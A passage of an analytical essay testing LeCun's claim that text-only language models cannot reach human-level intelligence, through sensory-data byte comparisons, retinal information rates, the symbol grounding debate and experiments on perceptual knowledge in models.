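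Erdil also estimates how much computation the brain performs while it learns. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, it performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in the first billion seconds of life (about 30 years). He thinks the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more than this, so the brain must have better learning methods for some tasks. LeCun would agree, but better methods might also work on text.

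### A machine that directs its own learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik outline what such a method might be. Their System A learns by observation, as infants learn to distinguish the sounds of their native language. System B learns by action, as toddlers learn to walk. Each system needs the other, because it is hard to tell causes from correlations by observation alone, and trial and error can take an enormous number of trials. System A learns a world model that lets System B rehearse its actions, and System B's actions give System A more informative data. A controller called System M uses signals such as prediction errors and energy levels to switch the agent between watching, acting, planning and replaying memories.

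System M stays fixed during the agent's life, so something else has to design it. Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent starts with settings φ, which act as its genes, and Systems A and B learn throughout a simulated life. The outer loop scores the whole life and adjusts φ for the next one. Each life provides only one data point, so the procedure would need millions of simulated lives. The researchers call the design a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

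Dupoux and colleagues fault language models for different reasons than LeCun usually gives. They describe pretraining as learning by observation and reinforcement learning from human feedback as learning by action. They object that engineers fix the order of the two in advance and that the model learns essentially nothing once people are using it. These objections have little to do with text, and they apply equally to a JEPA that engineers train on video and then freeze. Dupoux and colleagues also give reinforcement learning a larger role than LeCun did in his 2024 slides. If they are right, learning to drive in 20 hours takes more than a good world model, because the learner also has to work out what to practise.

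## A child's sensory input compared with training text

LeCun defends his second premise, that a world model must come from rich sensory data, by comparing the number of bytes that reach a small child's brain through the eyes with the number in a language model's training text. He first calculated that the child had received over 50 times more data than the model, and later that they had received about the same amount, but he draws the same conclusion from both calculations.

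### Two versions of the calculation

In the 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has about a million optic-nerve fibres, and he assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. The child has therefore received

2,000,000 × 10 × 57,600,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun compares this with a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each. On these figures, the child has received more data than the model after 300 waking hours. He gave Lex Fridman much the same numbers that year. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he also told Fridman that predicting words would probably not produce a world model, because "there's just not enough information there".

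The later version of LeCun's comparison appears in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview from after LeCun founded AMI Labs. LeCun now estimates that each fibre carries about one byte a second. His figure for text has grown, and The Next Web reports that he puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes.

| | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
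| Optic-nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Text in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Years a person would need to read the text | 170,000 | 400,000 |
| Child's total divided by text | 58 | about 1 |

The lower rate per fibre reduces the child's advantage tenfold, and the larger body of text reduces it another fivefold. Some of the growth in text seems to come from counting more bytes per token. The reading time in the 2024 slides is for a person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. If the later reading time is based on the same pace, the text contains about 2.3 × 10¹³ tokens, a little over twice as many as before. Each token must then be counted as about four bytes, close to the number of characters in a typical token, instead of two.

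The 2024 figures support the argument that there is too little training text. The later figures can't support it, because they show the child and the model receiving equal amounts of data. But LeCun's conclusion has not changed. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model, and infers that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". This follows only if a byte of video teaches something that a byte of text does not. That may well be true, but counting bytes can't establish it, because it is a claim about what the data contains.

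### How much the eye sends to the brain

LeCun's later figure agrees well with the best-known measurement. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve, in the retinas of guinea pigs. They projected short films of natural scenes onto each retina, with the kinds of motion that eyes normally encounter, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times. A cell's activity varies during a film, partly because the picture changes and partly because cells are noisy. The repetitions reveal how much of the variation is noise, so the researchers could subtract it:

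information rate = total entropy − noise entropy.

Entropy measures how varied a signal is, in bits, and one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. The average rates for different types of cell ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second. Koch and colleagues multiplied these by the number of cells of each type and got 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 fibres, an average of about 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes, per fibre each second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so they estimated that it sends data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection.

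The 2024 figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, looks more like an estimate of the most a fibre could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that maximum in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Under strong stimulation, they write, a fibre fires 50 spikes (electrical pulses) a second, which at about two bits per spike comes to 100 bits a second. The guinea-pig cells averaged three to eight spikes a second during the films.

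Even the lower figure is rough. Koch and colleagues did not measure human cells, and results vary between experiments. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only two or three for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. Koch and colleagues also added up the cells' output as if each cell's information were independent, though neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. In an experiment on salamander retinas, *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reports that the first few cells provided most of the available information about a moving bar's path. A bar's path is much simpler than a natural scene, so the overlap in ordinary vision may be smaller. The two eyes also receive nearly the same view, so the essay *Dissolving the deep learning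 sample efficiency gap* counts the second eye as adding only 20%.

Some estimates of visual input are far lower. According to *The restless brain*, about a million bits a second leave the retina, and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. At 10,000 bits a second, a four-year-old's visual cortex has received about 72 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the training text. Whether the child has received more data than the text contains can therefore depend on where along the visual pathway one counts.

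### Why redundancy matters

Much of what a child sees is repetitive, because the same surroundings reappear every day and each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. Text is redundant too, since English carries only about one bit of information per character, although computers usually store each character in eight. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects for the redundancy in text. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains, which is the size of the largest collection that developers of open models have reported. On the same assumptions, the ratio at age four would be about four. However, the figure for the eyes still includes the repetition in what a child sees.

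LeCun accepts that the child's data is redundant. As The Next Web paraphrases him, it is nevertheless dense with how the world works. Self-supervised learning actually needs redundancy, because a network can predict one part of the data from another only if the two have something in common. Information theory makes this precise:

H(future) = I(past; future) + H(future | past).

H(future) is the total information in what comes next. I(past; future) is the part you can predict from the past, and H(future | past) is the part you can't. A television tuned to no channel produces an enormous number of bits a second, but every dot is unpredictable, so a network could watch it for years without learning anything useful. A film of a ball rolling behind a sofa contains much less information, but a network could learn from it that hidden objects continue to exist. A JEPA is meant to represent the predictable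 part and ignore the rest.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses sensory data because it compresses well, but it also undermines LeCun's own calculation. If the static on an untuned television contains more bits than any film, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

Direct evidence shows that a model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata before training it on ordinary text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule, and the model had to work out the rule to predict the next pattern. Training first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns helped the model learn text more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens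 of ordinary web pages. The result supports the general idea behind LeCun's revised argument. However, the patterns came from abstract rules rather than from the senses, and they improved the model's prediction of text. To support LeCun's specific claim, researchers would have to compare equal amounts of video and text and test what models learn from each about the physical world.

### Ten bits a second

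Zheng and Meister arrive at a far smaller number by measuring how much information people use. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits a second. The rate is similar for tasks that don't involve the fingers, such as the memorisation stage of blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise the cube's arrangement out of 2⁶⁵ possibilities. That is 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Even someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

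The table shows how much sensory input a four-year-old would have received after 16,000 waking hours under each estimate. The training text in the later version of LeCun's calculation takes up about 10¹⁴ bytes as stored, or about 10¹³ bytes if each character is counted as one bit.

| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells, both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
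| Optic nerves, 2024 version (LeCun) | 160 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ |

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate used in the last row counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the difference is not counted. The language model's total is over 100,000 times the child's in that row, but the row does not measure what a child learns from. In a New York Times article by Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. These are examples of the non-verbal knowledge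 that LeCun thinks language models lack.

To answer the suggestion that people absorb much more without noticing, Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. Normally a kitten sees edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40. If a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister add that a brain doesn't have to learn such facts separately for each part of the visual field. Convolutional networks, which LeCun developed, also avoid this repetition.

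The kitten calculation measures how much the kittens learned, though, not how much experience they needed to learn it. Measuring a coin's bias to the nearest percentage point takes around 10,000 tosses, but the answer is one of about 100 possibilities, so it fits into seven bits. LeCun's figure counts the data a child receives, while Zheng and Meister's is closer to the amount learned. A world model could fit on a memory stick and still take years of observation to learn. The kittens also learned only which angles were common, and nobody has made a similar estimate for learning how objects fall, break or block one another.

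### Children who cannot see

Children born blind are a test for the argument based on the optic nerve. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He thinks that over 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he has not checked the figure. If he is right, a blind child receives less than a hundredth of the usual sensory data.

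Brodsky reports LeCun's answer that "for blind children, it's touch". LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, and hearing a little less. That contradicts Byrnes's figure, and neither LeCun nor Byrnes cites a measurement. If LeCun is right, touch alone gives a blind child about as many bytes as his calculation attributes to sight, and touch and hearing together provide nearly two-thirds of what a sighted child receives through all three senses.

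His answer is more convincing about the kind of data than about the amount. A blind child can drop a cup, hear it break and feel the pieces, and so learns about objects by acting on them. The intelligence of blind people shows that vision isn't required, but it doesn't show that a system could do without every sense. It is also strong evidence against the idea that human intelligence comes from the sheer volume of visual data.

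### The data or the learner

Children hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a round figure for what a child has heard by age 13. Developers of the leading open models train them on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. The child might need fewer words because sight, sound and touch have already taught it what the words refer to, or because the brain learns better from the same data. LeCun's calculation supports the first explanation, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for the second in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

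Dwarkesh considers whether a bigger network would be enough. In a widely used formula, a language model's prediction error is

E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other values to experiments. An infinitely large network would make the middle term disappear. If developers have divided their computing budget well between size and data, the last two terms are about equal, so the last one could then double without increasing the total error. With β around 0.3, this would let D shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. That is a tiny part of a 100,000-fold gap. The formula describes present-day networks trained on text, so a brain may follow a different curve, which is exactly Dwarkesh's point.

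Dwarkesh also cites blind and deaf people to argue that sensory data doesn't explain the gap. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less language than hearing people. He gives no figures for this, and a deaf child whose parents sign may receive plenty of language.

Experiments that change either the data or the learner give a mixed picture. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes several of them:

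- Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer use what they knew about things like ladders and spikes. Completion times rose from under two minutes to over 20. Much of people's apparent speed at learning the game came from earlier experience.
- EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a world model of a game and plans with it, played 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, and it beat people in 15 of the games. In Private Eye, which rewards long exploration, it scored 100 points against a person's 70,000 or so.
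- Some entrants in the BabyLM Challenge presented the text in a planned order, as a teacher might. This helped very little, so the order in which children meet language probably isn't their secret.

The first result shows that earlier data matters. The Atari scores show that a better learner can achieve a lot with little data, and that learner had a world model and planned with it, as LeCun recommends. The scores are better evidence for his proposed design than the byte calculation is, although an Atari game is much simpler than the real world.

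A more direct test would give a network what a child sees and hears. Recordings from cameras worn by young children are closer to this than internet video, but they leave out touch, and the network can't choose where to look or what to pick up. If the network learned badly from these recordings, either the missing senses or the learning method could explain it. Success would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the recorded part of a child's experience is enough.

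Robot developers already have more hours of data than any child. Gamble reports that the company Generalist trains on roughly 500,000 hours of physical interaction, recorded by devices that people wear during everyday tasks. That is about as many hours as 31 four-year-olds have been awake. Yet Dwarkesh notes that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. These recordings are not equivalent to childhood, but they make it doubtful that present systems lack only sensory data. Byrnes similarly says that nobody has an algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* partly disagrees, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few familiar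 additions, could learn to drive as well as a person, though the network would be too large for the computer in a car.

### Sufficiency and efficiency

LeCun often says both that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours and that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the largest language model. These claims are in tension. The comparison with text is only relevant if the child's 10¹⁴ bytes of sensory input count as training data. But if they do, people need about as much data as language models, and the 20 hours are a short final stage of training. Pretrained language models also learn some things quickly, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

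The evidence that people learn more efficiently than language models therefore comes from the number of words children hear, not from the byte comparison. That evidence is strong for language, but it doesn't show how much of children's advantage comes from their other sensory input. The byte comparison does show that about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual input, together with the other senses and the chance to act, are enough for a human brain to learn how everyday objects behave. It doesn't show that this much input is necessary, and evidence from blind children suggests that most of the visual input isn't. It also doesn't show that 10¹⁴ bytes of text are too few.

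The comparison applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers who want to add video have plenty of it. In his 2024 slides, LeCun notes that 16,000 hours of video is about what people upload to YouTube in 30 minutes.

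## Whether words can have meaning for a system without senses

Some critics say that a language model, like a book about kettles, can contain information about kettles without knowing what a kettle is. In their view, however much the training text contains, the word "kettle" refers to kettles only for the people who write and read it. This objection concerns grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it refers to. It is separate from LeCun's comparison of bytes because it could hold even if text left nothing out.

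### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. This would be very hard even for an adult learning a second language. Cryptologists manage something like it with ancient scripts, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world. For someone with no first language, Harnad thinks it would be impossible, because every definition would lead to more meaningless characters. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

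1. A symbol system manipulates its symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes.
2. Within the system, each symbol leads only to other symbols.
3. Symbols cannot get a meaning from other symbols that have none.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, like the words in a book.

Harnad thought a machine could escape this problem. It could learn from sensory input which features distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and attach the name "horse" to whatever detects them. It could then learn other words from definitions made up of words it had already grounded. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) argues similarly that people can use a dictionary once they know enough of its words. So even on Harnad's view, not every word needs its own link to the senses.

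Harnad's target was AI built from explicit rules. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them to learn the features. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the objection to networks that learn from text. In their story, A and B are English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller's argument is:

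1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives the expressions without the intentions.
3. Expressions alone don't provide enough evidence to work out the relation.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller add that the amount of text makes no difference. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the objection that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded.

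### Meaning from relations between words

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning has to involve anything outside language. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), describes theirs as a conceptual-role account, in which a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts and what follows from it. Someone who knows that an aunt is a parent's sister, and that her children are your cousins, understands much of what "aunt" means without having met one. Language models learn many relations of this kind, because training gives words used in similar contexts similar internal representations.

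The same relations between words can fit more than one world. Suppose a model has learned that east is opposite west and that both are at right angles to north. This would be equally true if "east" meant west and "west" meant east. The model may also have learned that the sun rises in the east, but that would also hold if "rises" meant sets. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, conclude that relations alone can't determine what words refer to. They make a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning is entirely their role in reasoning. For other words, something has to connect at least part of the network of relations to the world.

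### Reference inherited from other people

People often refer to things they have never encountered. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most people have had no contact with enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. They learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who had direct contact with it. A language model trained on human text could extend that chain. Chalmers makes the same argument about the name "Obama", which appears in the training text partly because of what Obama did.

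Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this causal link is needed but isn't enough. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
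- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts, such as a database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, solves Harnad's problem, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This counts against Harnad's solution, since a stored image of a horse needs a connection to horses just as the word does. Harnad could reply that a horse caused the image. But then the causal link grounds the image, and a word can have such a link too.

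Besides a causal link, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, whereas a brain cell that evolution selected to detect edges is wrong if it fires when there is no edge. Pretraining gives a language model the function of predicting the next token, which it can do correctly even when the text is false. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds another standard, because raters reward truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that models trained in this way can refer to things in the world. A critic could object that raters reward what they believe, so the model learns to agree with them. But teachers also correct children according to what they believe, and we don't conclude from this that the children's words refer to nothing.

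### The New York debate

On 24 March 2023, New York University held a public debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. The announcement by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness lists LeCun, Jacob Browning and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake on the "yes" side. Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan took the "no" side.

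Judging by the publications that Chalmers quotes, those who thought senses were necessary defended more than one thesis. Lake and Gregory Murphy held that word meaning in people and machines "must be grounded in perception and action". Browning and LeCun wrote that language models' common sense is "skin deep", which is closer to a claim about what the models can do. On the other side, experiments by Pavlick and her colleagues suggested that models trained on text about colours and directions organise these in nearly the same way as models that also learn from images.

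Chalmers reconstructs the grounding argument from two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. He disputes the second with a thought experiment by the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna holds that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any. He argues that it could do arithmetic, think about itself and form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts, and he finds no good theory that rules this out. Psychology supports the view that some concepts, such as red, are partly sensory, but not the view that every concept is, even the number two.

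Chalmers thinks that if the pure thinker could also exchange text with people, it could think about Obama and water as well, but still couldn't fully grasp redness. His debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), add riding a bicycle as another example. He concludes that language models don't need senses for understanding in general, or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks, but arguably do for some kinds of understanding. Asked whether current models understand, he answers "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He says models may behave as if they understand without experiencing anything, and that beyond this the question eventually becomes one about words.

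The floating man is weak evidence about machine learning. He comes into existence with his mind already developed, so the example shows at most that a mind without senses is possible, not that text could produce one. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. LeCun's premises are about what a system can learn, so the example does not refute them. The exceptions Chalmers allows also include physical skills, which are central to LeCun's case. The two therefore disagree less than their positions in the debate suggest.

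### From meaning to competence

Even if the grounding objection is right and the words of a text-only model mean nothing to it, that doesn't show that the model will perform worse than a person. A pocket calculator adds correctly whether or not its numerals refer to numbers. To reach a conclusion about human-level intelligence, the critic also needs the premise that a system whose words refer to nothing will fail at some tasks that people can do.

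Bender and Koller make a similar claim when they say that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. But a system that has learned general patterns can answer a new message without having memorised a reply. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. A plausible design might not work, but language models have read about ropes and levers, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. The amount of text a system learns from therefore affects its competence, even if it doesn't affect whether its words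 have meaning.

Bender and Koller also consider networks that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They say that if such networks became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would perhaps show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That answer is consistent with their view, but if critics can treat every success this way, their claim about meaning no longer predicts anything about performance.

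Theories of reference give a reason to doubt the extra premise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Chalmers applies this to two physically identical thinkers that communicate in text, one on each planet. One uses "water" to refer to H₂O and the other uses it to refer to XYZ, but their internal processing is the same, so they would give the same answers to the same questions. On a strictly causal theory, a third duplicate that formed by chance would refer to nothing, yet it would answer just as well, so lacking reference need not make a system less capable.

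The premise looks more plausible for tasks that involve identifying objects. The octopus could not point to a coconut. Bender and Koller give the example of a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, which is then asked to count the dogs jumping in a picture. They admit that the test is unfair, because nothing in the training connects the words to the pictures. But that connection may be fairly easy to add. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2023), who trained a simple linear map from an image network's representations to the input of a language model. This was often enough to produce accurate captions. Bender and Koller are right that text alone doesn't provide the map, but the language model had already learned much of what it needed to use one.

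Chalmers also compares two versions of GPT-4, only one of which could read images. They scored about the same on standardised tests such as law exams. This supports his view that senses add little to performance on verbal tasks, but the comparison did not test physical tasks such as clearing a table.

LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the premise that words have no meaning for a system without senses. In April 2026, he called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). That is a claim about competence, which experiments can test without a theory of meaning.

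### Images and the results of actions

The philosopher John Searle thought that cameras would not make words meaningful to a computer. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". If he is right, training on video won't make words meaningful to LeCun's systems either. The brain, though, also receives only nerve signals from the eyes. Searle could answer that brains differ from computers in some other way, but then a lack of senses is not the main problem with language models.

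Chalmers points out that text-only and multimodal models both process strings of binary numbers, and that software can write out an image file as text. He therefore finds it unclear why only multimodal models should have sensory concepts. He tentatively suggests that a text-only model could have them too, at least when it processes images written out as text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is enough to make a system's words refer to things. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, connects words to pictures, but they see nothing in its training that gives it the function of representing the world correctly. By the same reasoning, a JEPA trained only on recorded video would not refer to anything either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but its developers didn't train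 the model on whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room, where it learned that an object was called "a dax" and earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up the dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words refer to the virtual objects.

On this account, what matters is whether success and failure in the world shape the training, and for programming they now do. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on Java code, without any program's inputs and outputs, could not learn what the code does. They accepted that unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could provide partial grounding. Developers who run a model's programs and reward the ones that work supply much more of the information about inputs and outputs that the Java example left out. The octopus argument therefore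 has little force against what such a model learns about code, but more against what it learns about kettles and bicycles, which it can't learn about by running a program.

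## How much knowledge of the physical world text contains

A text-only model can't check what its training text says about kettles and bicycles, so its information about them depends on what people have written down. In their 2022 essay, *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that what people have written down is too little, because much of what people know is not verbal. They see language as one of several kinds of representation, good at expressing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at expressing irregular shapes, motion, the workings of a complex mechanism or the movements a surfer makes on a wave. Pictures, maps and recordings express some of this more easily, and some of it exists only as skill. They point out that reading a musical score is very different from hearing the music, and different again from being able to play it.

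Browning and LeCun accept that language models have some genuine understanding, since a model must learn to solve word problems if it is to predict the answers. But they call this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon. They conclude that a system trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence, even if it trains until "the heat death of the universe".

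Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. These turned out to be limits of 2022 models rather than of language. Unlike surfing, long division is a procedure that people can write down completely, so a system that follows the written steps has the skill.

They also infer too quickly that knowledge is missing from text because it is hard to put into a sentence. Nobody can describe a coastline well in prose, but a table of coordinates, which is also text, can describe it precisely. What text contains depends on how much people have written about each kind of physical knowledge. People have written down an enormous number of explicit facts, such as the melting point of lead. It is less clear how much they have written down about facts too obvious to mention, quantities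 and spatial layout, and skill in moving.

### Facts too obvious to mention

People write about what is surprising or useful to know and leave out what their readers already take for granted. Researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but not ordinary landings, so a reader who took the number of reports at face value would conclude that most flights crash. Similarly, few people ever write that a cup stays where you put it, or that a person's legs still exist when a wall hides them.

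Reporting bias makes common sense harder to learn from text, but not impossible. More text of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, because obvious facts are still mentioned too rarely relative to other facts. But a model can often infer an obvious fact from sentences that presuppose it. "She had to duck to get through the door" implies that people can usually walk through doors upright. Dictionaries, school textbooks and books for small children also state many things that adults rarely say to each other.

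### What a single utterance leaves open

Browning and LeCun also stress that a sentence conveys little without its context. In "the box was in the pen", the pen could be a writing tool or a toddler's playpen. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) formalizes this observation by proving that no system can recover everything speakers mean from their words alone, however much text it has read.

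Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes the surroundings and the earlier conversation. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains once a listener knows the words. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the words leave and the context removes. Mandarin speakers, for example, often drop pronouns, so someone may ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" If the words leave four people equally likely as the subject, the uncertainty is two bits. It disappears if the listener can see whom the speaker is looking at, so both bits belong to I(M; C | U).

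A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are K possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(K − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is never more than one bit. With four equally likely meanings, the formula gives a maximum p of one quarter, the same as guessing at random. A better network can't do better, because it computes its representation from the words and can't add information about the meaning that the words lack.

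Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Each line had one intended pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of the lines. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict this pronoun from the internal activity of six models, three of which had also learned from images. A simple rule of using the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time. The models did little better than this, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93%.

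That ceiling is less certain than the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun, so their calculation ignores clues in the rest of the line. They also assume, without testing, that Chinese speakers who know the context can work out the missing pronoun. Part of the missing context is the earlier dialogue, text that a language model would normally have.

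The theorem has little bearing on whether text can teach a system how the world works. Someone who finds a note reading "Put it on the table" can't know what "it" was, but a million such notes would show that tables hold things up. The same limit applies to a person with decades of sensory experience, so the theorem can't show that a system needs senses while it is learning. It shows only that understanding a particular speaker often requires knowing the situation.

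### Colours and sounds recovered from text

Colour provides a more direct test, because a text-only model receives no visual input and psychologists have measured how people perceive colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. They placed each sample in a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference, then tested whether three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, arranged the 18 most common colour words in a similar way.

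The similarity was real but modest. On a scale where 1 means that two arrangements rank all pairs of colours in the same order and 0 means no relation, the best result was 0.33. Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' representations to positions in the colour space. It explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. But simple counts of the words that appear near each colour word scored 72 on the same measure, so they already contained most of this information. The text supplied much of the arrangement of the colours, but the researchers had to supply the link between the words and the colours people see, by fitting the map to examples of the correct positions.

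Later models do much better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of stimuli. After three worked examples, the models rated how similar people would find each pair. The table gives the best model's correlation with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

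| What the models judged | Stimuli | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
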